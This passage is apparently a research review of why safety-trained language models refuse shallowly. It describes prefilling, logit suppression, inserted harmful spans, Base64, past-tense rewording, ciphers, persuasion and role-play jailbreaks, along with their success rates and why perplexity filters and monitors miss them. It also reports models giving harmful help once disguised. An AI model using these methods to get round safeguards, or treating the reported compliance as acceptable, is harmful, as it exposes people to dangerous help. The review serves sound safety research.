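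Rachidy and colleagues tested three small open models on 520 harmful requests, using an attack that forced responses to open agreeably and suppressed words associated with refusal. The training reduced the attack success rate from 89.29% to 8.53% on Llama 3.2 3B, from 94.74% to 13.14% on Mistral 7B, and from 92.63% to 34.94% on Llama 2 7B. Recovery training, which teaches a model to return to refusal and also helps against attacks on sampling settings, left the rate on Llama 2 at 59.42%. This attack suppresses the words the model would use to return to refusal.

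Without the attack, the models still mostly refused in the normal way. The share of harmful requests they openly refused fell by less than two percentage points for Llama 2 and Mistral, and from 95.77% to 85.64% for Llama 3.2.

The results depended heavily on the training objective. The main version used contrastive preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that also directly rewards the model for making the safe answer likely. With standard DPO and the same data, the attack still succeeded 72.63% of the time on Llama 3.2. This may be because DPO can widen the gap between the safe and harmful answers by making both less likely, as long as the harmful one's probability falls further, so the model may never learn to write the safe one.

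These results suggest that the original models relied heavily on being able to refuse in familiar words, and that this reliance came from their training. The same models could learn to withhold harmful content without those words. This learning carried over from 100 instructions to a different set of 520, so the models hadn't just memorised safe answers to particular questions. But they may have learned only a second output pattern, turning to safety advice after agreeing to a harmful request. The attack's agreeable opening closely resembled the openings in the training data, and Rachidy and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence by suppressing the safe answers too.

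### Does a small chance of harm count against values?

The conclusion that harmful knowledge remains in the model is separate from the conclusion that refusal is a matter of probability, though the two are easily conflated when interpreting these attacks. The logit attacks are good evidence that the knowledge remains, because a competent harmful answer has to draw on something the model has learned. Repeated sampling is weaker evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results don't directly show what the model's parameters retain. In any case, harmful knowledge is little evidence of a model's values, since a toxicologist can know how to poison people and be firmly against doing it.

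The second conclusion follows partly from the mathematics. No token has a probability of exactly zero unless a cut-off such as top-p removes it, so even a model with a real aversion to harm would sometimes produce a bad token. A small chance of a harmful answer still matters for safety, since at a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million chance produces an average of one harmful answer a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest chance of a harmful answer.

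The size of the chance can be more revealing, because it also depends on whether the model stops after it has begun a harmful answer. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 1% of the time and then has an even chance of stopping at each of the next ten sentences. It will complete a harmful answer about once in 100,000 tries. If it finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts, it will complete one about once in 110 tries.

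It also matters which requests have unstable refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Requests involving copyright were by far the least stable, while the 15 about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. A person with good values might also waver over whether quoting a song does any harm. But 20 tries can easily miss occasional answers, since a model that answers a request 5% of the time still has about a 36% chance of refusing it 20 times in a row.

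Angell and colleagues report the result that is hardest to reconcile with a stable aversion to harm. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to make a jailbreak. The rewordings generally kept the meaning but could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of the 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect, but a model responding mainly to the harm should have treated these two wordings much more alike.

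## Why does training concentrate refusal at the start of an answer, and can later words undo it?

The aligned models that Qi and colleagues measured differed from their base models mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, even though safety training uses whole answers and the usual method doesn't limit refusal to the opening words. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute it to missing training examples, and others to how the training signal spreads along an answer. If the first explanation is right, better examples should help, but a problem in how all such models learn would be harder to fix.

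### Training rarely shows a recovery

Qi and colleagues point to the lack of training answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. A model needs such examples to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning don't produce them, because someone who intends to refuse doesn't start by giving harmful instructions.

Reinforcement learning could fill this gap, because the model learns from its own answers, including bad ones. But once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it has few harmful openings to learn from. Suppose it writes one in every 1,000 answers, and recovers by going on to refuse in 1% of those cases. In 10,000 answers it will write about ten harmful openings, and there is roughly a 90% chance that it recovers from none of them, in which case training has no recovery to reward. Training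 can still penalise the harmful answers, but making harmful openings rarer reduces the penalty just as well as learning to stop after one.

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model never writes the first harmful token but always continues if someone supplies it. Training can't correct this because a model with a real aversion to harm would produce the same refusals during training, so both would receive the same training signal.

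*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where they could learn harmful behaviour. In one setting, two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned a good deal of it, while chat models of the same size learned little or none. The paper's explanation is that this kind of training can reinforce only what a model already generates, and safety training had made harmful behaviour rare in the chat models. By the same logic, a model that never writes a harmful opening gets no practice at recovering from one.

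Qi and colleagues then created the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, cut off a harmful answer to each after at most 100 tokens, and attached a refusal directly to the fragment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these examples, together with ordinary refusals and harmless requests. Over the later tokens of harmful answers, its predictions then differed from the base model's much more than before, so training can change predictions at later positions. This doesn't prove that the lack of such examples caused the original problem, because adding them would also help if the rival explanations were correct.

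### Predictable words teach little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Bochen Lyu and colleagues, explains why training a model on complete refusals might barely change how it predicts their later words. A base model already readily continues a refusal that has begun, so training it to predict the rest teaches it little.

The size of this effect follows from the loss function. For a single token, the fine-tuning loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token $c$. With logits $z$ and a temperature of 1,

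$$L = -\ln P(c) = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -(1 - P(c))$$

The minus sign means that training raises this logit, and the size of the push is 1 minus the token's probability. A token at 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a token at 0.98 gets 0.02, almost 50 times less. A base model assigns low probability to the words that start a refusal, so they get a strong push. The last words of a stock apology get hardly any, because the words before them already make them likely.

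A model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening of an answer also shifts the logits later in it. These shifts have little effect on predictions that are already near-certain. If two tokens are equally likely, a shift of 0.1 in one logit changes their probabilities by about 2.5 percentage points. If one of them has a probability of 0.98, the same shift changes it by only about 0.2 points.

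Lyu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem about supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It mainly assumes that, beyond some position in each training answer, the base model gives every next token a probability close to 1. It also assumes that the model's predictions respond smoothly to changes in its weights, that the gradient of the loss stays bounded, and that the learning rate is small enough for the number of training steps. Under these conditions, the trained model's predictions beyond that position stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. The proof considers one update at a time. Each update may make the later predictions slightly less certain, but they stay certain enough that the next update also barely changes them.

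The theorem requires a smaller learning rate as the number of training steps grows, which limits how far training can move the weights in total. It therefore doesn't show that later predictions stay the same no matter how long training continues.

The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues tested it on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at only about 0.5. The average push on these later tokens is therefore about 0.5, which is roughly half of what a surprising opening token gets and far more than a fiftieth. A refusal also has far more later tokens than opening ones. And if we can assume a certainty of at most 0.5, the theorem's limit on how sensitive later predictions are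 becomes so loose that any predictions would satisfy it.

Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurement supports only a softer version of the assumption, but note that a probability of 0.5 is high for one exact word in open-ended text. The softer version may well be right. A base model can give the next word a probability of only 0.5 and still be almost certain to continue the refusal, because most of the other likely words also continue it. Training on those later words would then teach the model a preferred phrasing but have little effect on safety. However, this argument depends on what the words mean, and the theorem is about exact tokens.

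### Do gradients fade along the answer?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the concentration of refusal at the start of an answer to the structure of training. They argue that later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so the weights behind them should receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On this view, safety training starts to change the whole answer, but the change remains incomplete in the later part.

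Neither reason is convincing as stated. These models pass every position through the same number of layers, so a later token doesn't have a longer chain of computation behind it. They also use the same weights at every position, so no weights are specific to the early tokens.

Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence comes from comparing finished models. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between a base and an aligned Llama 3 model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. This result confirms the pattern that Qi and colleagues found but doesn't explain it.

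They also counted "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. With harmful requests, they found about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 with harmless requests. They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished learning, but the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation, formatting and common words.

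Their decoding experiment is more informative. At each step they lowered the logits of the base-favoured tokens, in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2% and changed most ordinary benchmark scores by no more than a point or two. Because the adjustment only amplifies differences that training had already produced, the aligned model's shift towards safe tokens was apparently still present after four harmful tokens, but too weak to change the output in nearly half of the cases. "Incomplete learning" is a fair name for that, even if the proposed cause is doubtful. However, four tokens is a very short opening, and the shift might not persist after several hundred.

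### When the harm is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers another explanation, which covers training that scores whole answers. Let $h_t$ be the harm to expect from an answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

$$g_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

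The covariance is large when the choice of the next token $y_t$ strongly affects the expected harm, and zero when it has no effect. At the first position, a refusing token might lead to an expected harm of 0 and a complying token to 0.9, so training favours the refusing token. Twenty tokens into a refusal, the expected harm might be 0.01 whichever token comes next, so the gradient there is zero.

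The gradient also vanishes deep inside a harmful answer if the model never recovers from that point. Every next word then leads to the same harm, so the model gets no signal that would teach it to recover. The formula averages over answers the model itself writes, so harmful openings count for little once they are rare. This is the mathematical form of the reinforcement-learning half of Qi and colleagues' explanation.

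Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. This strictly holds only if the early tokens fully determine how harmful the answer is. In practice they seldom do, since an answer that turns into a refusal after one harmful sentence does less damage than one that runs to the end. When the early tokens determine most of the harm, Young's mathematics implies that later tokens receive a weak training signal rather than none.

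### A harmful span inside a refusal

All these explanations concern why the opening of an answer gets most of the training. Autoregressive consistency also implies that the opening should have no special influence, and that a change of direction later in the answer should change what follows it.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. They paired a harmful request with a proper refusal, cut the refusal off at a random point, and added a short piece of a harmful answer. The model continued from there. This requires the same control over the answer as prefilling, but the supplied text begins with a refusal.

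The models continued without returning to refusal in more than 75% of cases, and the rate generally rose with the length of the harmful span. Even ten harmful tokens could redirect a refusal already under way. Lyu and colleagues also tried the attack on a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. There, the refusal before the span gave no measurable protection, as a 25-token span succeeded 76.6% of the time inside a refusal and 75.3% at the start of the answer.

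This result contradicts the view that the first few tokens settle the rest of an answer. The answer opened with exactly the refusal that safety training teaches, and later text still undid it. The result is consistent with the narrower claim that training changed the model's behavior only on the opening tokens, and that claim even helps to explain it. If an aligned model behaves like its base model everywhere else, it will continue the most recent text, whatever came before. If so, a developer can't make an answer safe by securing only its first words.

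The measurement is rough because Lyu and colleagues used phrase matching on the next 50 tokens, so an answer that turned to something harmless would count as a success. The rates are also averages over random positions, so they don't show whether a span near the end of a refusal works as well as one near its beginning.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) controlled position in a different way, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Kwon prefilled an agreeable opening and then strengthened the model's internal signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Strengthening the signal across the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens restored refusal in 41% of cases. Strengthening it over only the first half of that span restored refusal in 42%, compared with 6% for only the second half, even at double strength, and 9% for only the very start.

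The sensitive stretch in this model is therefore longer than a single token but still short. Some of the gap between the halves may come from the set-up, since a change in the second half leaves only about ten tokens for a refusal to appear. Otherwise the result fits the insertion experiment, where a new harmful span outweighed the refusal before it. By the second half, the harmful text was long enough to outweigh a renewed signal that the request was harmful. Kwon found a similar dependence on the supplied words in a base model, so safety training probably doesn't cause it.

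### Telling the explanations apart

Measuring gradients during safety training would test Bach and colleagues' explanation against Lyu and colleagues'. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama 2 on harmful answers, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens, which were also the ones the model had given the lowest probability. This fits the idea that less probable tokens produce larger gradients, but it doesn't separate the effect of probability from that of position, and the training was meant to remove refusals, not teach them. A better test would compare early and late tokens of equal probability in the same refusals. If position itself weakens the training signal, the later tokens should have smaller gradients.

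Lyu and colleagues' explanation and Qi and colleagues' also lead to different predictions about varied training data. Suppose developers trained a model on refusals so diverse that a base model couldn't guess their later words. If predictability is the cause, training should change the later words much more. If the cause is the lack of harmful beginnings, the model should still fail after a prefilled harmful opening, because none of its examples started with one.

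Young proposes measuring the KL divergence from the base model and the probability of returning to refusal at later positions of a harmful answer. Because all positions share the same weights, training on the opening can change later predictions as a side effect. Young shows that such changes are unrelated to harm. The aligned model would then differ from its base model late in the answer without being any more likely to return to refusal. Bach and colleagues' decoding experiment is some evidence against this, since the differences between the models that it exaggerated mattered for safety, at least just after a four-token opening.

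One existing result favours the explanation that models refuse mainly at the start of an answer because their training examples lack later refusals. Zhang and colleagues restored refusals after hundreds of harmful tokens by inserting the marker that opens an assistant turn. They attribute this to safety training in which refusals repeatedly follow that marker. If the long context were what weakened refusal, the marker should have had little effect so far into the text.

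More than one of these causes could affect the same model, because a typical chat model goes through both kinds of training they concern. Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while Young's argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning.

### Does refusal have to be shallow?

None of the explanations implies that training has to concentrate refusal at the start. Lyu and colleagues' theorem applies only where the base model finds the training answers easy to predict, and a recovery example, which places a refusal in the middle of harmful instructions, is very hard to predict. If the refusal's first word has a probability of 0.001, the gradient on that word's logit has a magnitude of 0.999, however far into the answer the word comes. Recovery examples therefore supply a strong gradient later in the answer, where ordinary refusals supply a weak one.

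Young's impossibility result likewise holds only for standard objectives. Young adds a penalty for failing to return to refusal after a harmful beginning, and works out the best response to it. If the base model has a probability $p_0$ of starting a refusal at some later point, and the penalty there has strength $\beta$, the new probability is

$$p^* = \frac{p_0 e^{\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\beta}}$$

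With $p_0$ at 0.001, a penalty of strength 5 raises the probability to about 13%, and one of strength 7 raises it to about 52%. The model has another chance to turn back at each new token, so even 13% could stop most harmful answers fairly soon. The calculation assumes that training can adjust each position's predictions freely, which may not be true of a real network. Young also warns that the penalty might have to be impractically strong deep inside a harmful answer, where a base model almost never turns back.

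Recovery training helps models stop partway through a harmful answer, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four benchmarks. The ordinary aligned version refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each benchmark, while a version with recovery training refused in 47% to 61%. Given that improvement, their conclusion that such training merely pushes the point of failure deeper seems too harsh. Still, these models refuse almost every time at the start of a turn, and the recovery-trained version falls far short of that. Lyu and colleagues also found that training on harmful openings protects less well against harmful spans inserted later in the answer.

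## Why does rewording or disguising a request change the model's decision?

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can undo a refusal even if nobody designed the new wording as a jailbreak. The model may have learned to refuse only certain phrasings, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or the reworded request may be more innocent.

### Abilities that reach further than refusals

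The standard explanation is mismatched generalisation, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*. A model learns to read and follow instructions from an enormous and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower set of examples. Some requests therefore fall within its abilities but outside its safety training, and it answers them as if it had no such training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same gap as overfitting of the safety training to the patterns in its data.

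Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They encoded 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, then labelled the model's answers by hand. An answer counted as unclear if the model hadn't understood the request or had answered a different one.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain request | Harmful answers, Base64 | Refusals, Base64 | Unclear, Base64 |
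|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, looks the safest only because it couldn't read Base64. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, since each new ability adds another way to phrase a harmful request. They argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

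However, this attack also told the model to answer in Base64, which mattered a great deal. With only the request in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests and Claude to none. With only the answer in Base64, the rates were 6% and 3%. An encoded answer can't open with the usual words of apology, so the attack may have worked partly by keeping the model from starting its standard refusal, as prefilling does.

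The same problem affects requests that involve code or data. Asking for the answer in JSON, a common data format that normally starts with a bracket, raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers to 34% and Claude's to 9%. Yoosuf and colleagues recast requests as database queries, which could have a similar side effect if it also changes the form of the answer. An experiment testing whether refusal depends on the form of the request should keep the form of the answer fixed.

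### Asking in the past tense

A model that can read English can read the past tense, so poor comprehension can't explain why it would answer a harmful request only after the request is put in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each of 100 harmful requests 20 times as a question about how people did such things in the past. The attack succeeded on a request if at least one rewrite obtained a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4. The table gives the share of requests on which it succeeded.

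| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 rewrites | Future tense, 20 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

Judged by Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, the past-tense attack's success rate was 65% on GPT-4o and 25% on Claude. A single rewrite already succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o, so repeated tries don't explain the effect. If every request had had the same chance, 20 tries would have succeeded on practically all of them, so GPT-4o must have refused some requests much more consistently than others. Across the models, the attack worked least well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain telltale words that remain in any tense, which would fit a refusal triggered by vocabulary.

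"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" offers two explanations for why rewording a harmful request in the past tense gets past refusals more often than rewording it in the future tense. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events, or the models may treat historical questions as more innocent. Treating them that way would be partly reasonable, since historians do ask how people committed crimes. But the judge compared each answer with the original request, and instructions are just as usable when written in the past tense.

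The rewriting also changed more than the verbs. For example, a request to write a post encouraging drunk driving became a question about how people had encouraged it. *PAST2HARM* (2026) tried the same idea on multimodal models and found that mechanically replacing the verbs was much less effective than a full rewrite. The original result therefore shows that models are sensitive to historical framing, not just grammatical tense.

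Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested whether the missing examples were the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a stock refusal and mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested the resulting model on the other 50 requests and on harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
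|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, and the improvement also extended to requests outside the training set. Mismatched generalisation predicts this, because the model already understood the questions and lacked only examples of refusing them. But the rise in mistaken refusals suggests that the model partly learned to avoid certain topics, as well as to recognise harm in a new tense.

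### What newer models do

The past-tense attack still worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, succeeding on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, though many of the answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 60 prohibited questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust but most vulnerable to questions put in the past tense. Its own reasoning model o3 was more resistant, while GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 were jailbroken much more consistently. OpenAI gave no separate success rate for the past tense, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures. They do show that several leading models, all of which now have successors, still had the weakness a year after it was published.

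In one of OpenAI's examples, both Claude models were asked about past tactics for promoting racism and described segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, much as a history textbook would. OpenAI counted this as a failure, but it is arguably a good answer to a different question. In another example, o4-mini explained in detail how restaurant owners had forged records and tampered with meters to deceive inspectors. A dishonest owner could use that answer directly, so putting the request in the past tense did obtain the help originally sought.

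A model may look safe against translated requests only because it doesn't understand them. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted some requests in languages with little written text, apparently because they couldn't follow what was asked.

### Teaching a model a cipher

A cleaner test would change the form of a request without changing its meaning, and check separately that the model understands the altered version. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, published in September. Their main disguise was a cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. Before GPT-4.1 mini learned the cipher, it answered no questions correctly in it and gave no harmful answers.

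They taught the cipher to some models by fine-tuning and to others by putting about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. They then sent 100 harmful requests in plain English and in cipher, decoded the answers, and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was. In the main version, a tenth of the teaching examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. A second version used only harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers in each.

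| Model | Plain English, some harmful examples | Cipher, some harmful examples | Plain English, harmless examples only | Cipher, harmless examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 3.7% | 67.7% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned | 18.7% | 69.7% | 17.3% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples in prompt | 2.3% | 43.0% | 1% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, examples in prompt | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0% | 28% |

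The versions with only harmless examples are the fairer test, since the harmful examples in the others partly taught the models to comply. Without them, Gemini's rate fell from 43.0% to 11%. Claude's rate rose, perhaps because the harmful examples had made it more likely to refuse. But learning to use the cipher from harmless examples was enough to make all four models give harmful answers more often in cipher than in plain English.

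Li and colleagues ran several controls to rule out other explanations. One tested whether the model understood the cipher by turning each harmful request into a harmless one of the same kind, so that an article on trafficking endangered species became an article on protecting them. The Llama model trained with some harmful examples fulfilled 91.7% of these harmless requests in plain English and 87.3% in cipher. It therefore understood the cipher about as well as plain English, and it gave harmful answers to 67.7% of the harmful requests in cipher.

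Matched requests are also a better check of the model's understanding than exam questions, which can underestimate it. Adding many random characters to the cipher text reduced the model's exam scores almost to zero, but the model still gave harmful answers to 45% of the harmful requests and coherently followed 28% of the matched harmless ones.

Fine-tuning did not appear to wear away Llama's safety training, since its rate of complying with harmful requests in plain English stayed at 1.7% after training on harmless examples. Adding plain-English refusals to the training data barely changed the rate in cipher, from 40.3% to 38.3%, but adding the same refusals in cipher cut it to 8.3%, with little effect on exam scores. Llama therefore needed more training to refuse in cipher, although it could use its general knowledge there without any.

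In one control, the models wrote out each request in plain English before answering. This cut the rate of harmful answers to cipher requests from 40.3% to 14.3% in Llama and from 49.3% to 20.7% in Gemma. The models could decode the requests and could refuse the same requests in English, but they often failed to do both unless they wrote out the plain version first. One possible reason is that a model may decide whether to refuse in its first few tokens, before it has fully worked out what an encoded request means.

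### Missing the harm, or recognising it and helping anyway

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways a disguise can succeed. In a refusal failure, the model detects that the request is harmful but doesn't refuse. In what they call semantic evasion, the disguise keeps the request from triggering the model's safety behaviour at all. Fixing a refusal failure requires a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing, while fixing semantic evasion requires the model to detect harmful requests in more forms.

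Most jailbreaks in ordinary language have been classed as refusal failures, in which the model recognises the harm but answers anyway. This is partly because the harmful answer comes out in readable text, but readable text doesn't show that the model recognised the harm. The o1 models' reasoning summaries are better evidence, because they sometimes included a statement that a past-tense question might be harmful, and the model then answered it. With the cipher, models mostly refused again once they wrote the request in English, which suggests that they had trouble recognising the harm in the enciphered version. Researchers could also test recognition by asking a model, in the same disguise, whether a request is harmful, or by looking for signs of recognition in its activations.

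If a model refuses a request but answers a paraphrase that asks for the same help, that is good evidence that refusal depends on wording. Failing to refuse an encoded request is good evidence only if the model can follow matched harmless requests in the same code. Past-tense questions are easy to understand, but changing the tense can change what is being asked. A cipher avoids that problem because it preserves the exact meaning, but the model may be unfamiliar with it. Since the two tests have different weaknesses and both suggest that form matters, refusal in these models probably did depend largely on form. The models that failed the cipher test could still have a real aversion to harm, though, if they didn't recognize the harm in the encoded requests.

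### Why filters miss fluent disguises

Developers can also screen prompts before they reach the model. Many such defences look for text that is statistically odd, and the usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If a language model gives every token in a prompt a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Optimised suffixes usually score far higher, so a filter can catch them by flagging prompts above a threshold. A past-tense question scores about the same as any other question.

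Pratap and colleagues audited six defences in August 2026, using 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts and six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were fluent, and many used role play or invented scenarios. One of the defences, a perplexity filter, flagged none of 3,000 test records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Those records cover the same 100 prompts at five thresholds, so they are not 3,000 independent tests. The prompts were no more surprising than harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most ordinary users.

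Other defences alter the prompt to disrupt the attack, and they failed for a related reason. The average attack success rate was 13.33% with no defence. Deleting text from the end of the prompt left it at 13.16%, whether the defence removed a tenth of the prompt or half, because the harmful meaning ran through the whole text. Paraphrasing the prompt also failed to lower the rate (16.00%), because a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful request. Scrambling some characters raised the average to 15.17%, and raised the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that Phi-4's refusals depended on surface wording, which the scrambling disturbed. That would fit the other evidence in this section, but with 30 combinations of model and defence, one increase of that size could be chance.

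The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. When the attacker spread a harmful goal over four polite messages, those same four models gave harmful help in 5.0% (OLMo-3.1) to 75.7% (DeepSeek-r1) of conversations. Across all six models, a monitor that read the whole conversation after each message flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks, and 15.1% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded.

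## Why do persuasion and role play work on models trained to refuse?

Persuasion and role play often leave the harm in a request visible, whereas a cipher can hide it. The user offers a reason to help, applies pressure, or asks the model to answer as somebody else, and the model complies with a request it refused when asked plainly.

Besides mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives as a cause of jailbreaks. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims are compatible for most requests, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or writing an unlikely continuation of the text.

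They tested the idea by adding simple instructions to the 32 harmful requests from their Base64 experiment. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 had answered 3% of these requests. When told to begin with a particular agreeable phrase, it gave harmful answers to 22%, compared with 6% when the required opening was only a greeting. When told not to apologise or use the usual words of refusal, it answered 25%, and when those rules were reversed, it answered none. The instructions to open agreeably and to avoid refusal wording both look harmless, and training discourages models from ignoring harmless instructions. Once GPT-4 had obeyed, its opening words made a harmful continuation more likely, much as a prefilled opening does.

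The KL penalty in preference training gives one version of this conflict a precise form. Suppose training reached its ideal solution, and every refusal earned one reward and every compliant answer another. The odds of refusing would then be

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{comply})} = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{refuse})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{comply})} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for refusing and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\Delta r/\beta$ is 5, training multiplies the base model's odds of refusing by about 148. With base odds of 1 to 10, the trained model refuses about 94% of the time. If an instruction or a fictional scene lowers the base odds to 1 to 1,000, the trained model refuses only about 13% of the time, although the reward for refusing hasn't changed.

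Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't resolve the conflict, because it comes from the training objective. That seems right, but the formula also shows that a model can still learn to refuse if the extra reward is large enough. Developers can therefore make safety take priority for the kinds of prompt they train on.

Conflict between a model's objectives explains jailbreaks that give the model instructions better than it explains those that give reasons to comply. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* attributes the effect of claiming an educational or research purpose to this conflict, arguing that such claims strengthen the pull towards being helpful. But a stated purpose might instead make the request look less harmful, in which case being helpful and avoiding harm may not conflict.

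### Forty ways to persuade a model

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of persuasion as a jailbreak, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They drew on research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing to list 40 persuasion techniques, grouped into 13 strategies. The techniques range from logical appeals and expert endorsements to flattery, time pressure and threats. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using any of them.

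The first experiment covered 42 harmful requests in 14 categories. Each request was rewritten 20 times with each technique, and the resulting 33,600 prompts were sent to GPT-3.5. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 effectively blocked the plain requests, but logical appeals and endorsements by authorities succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories. Threats succeeded less often. Requests about fraud and illegal activity were the easiest to get through, and those about hate and harassment were among the harder ones.

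The study's best-known result comes from its second experiment, in which Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 harmful requests, up to ten times over, until one attempt succeeded. They obtained harmful answers to 92% of the requests from Llama 2, 94% from GPT-3.5 and 92% from GPT-4. This method allowed up to 400 attempts per request, so even a small chance of success per attempt could add up to a high rate. Zeng and colleagues compared their method with other attacks, but not with sending the plain request equally often. The first experiment is better evidence that persuasion works, because they scored every prompt separately.

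"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" also suggests that more capable models may be more susceptible because they understand persuasion better, based on GPT-4 complying sooner than GPT-3.5. But after three rounds, GPT-4 had complied with 88% of the harmful requests and GPT-3.5 with 86%, a difference of one request in 50, and after ten rounds GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead. Two Claude models of the time gave no harmful answers in three rounds. How developers had trained a model evidently mattered much more than any effect of capability this experiment could detect.

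### Persuasive and plain requests compared

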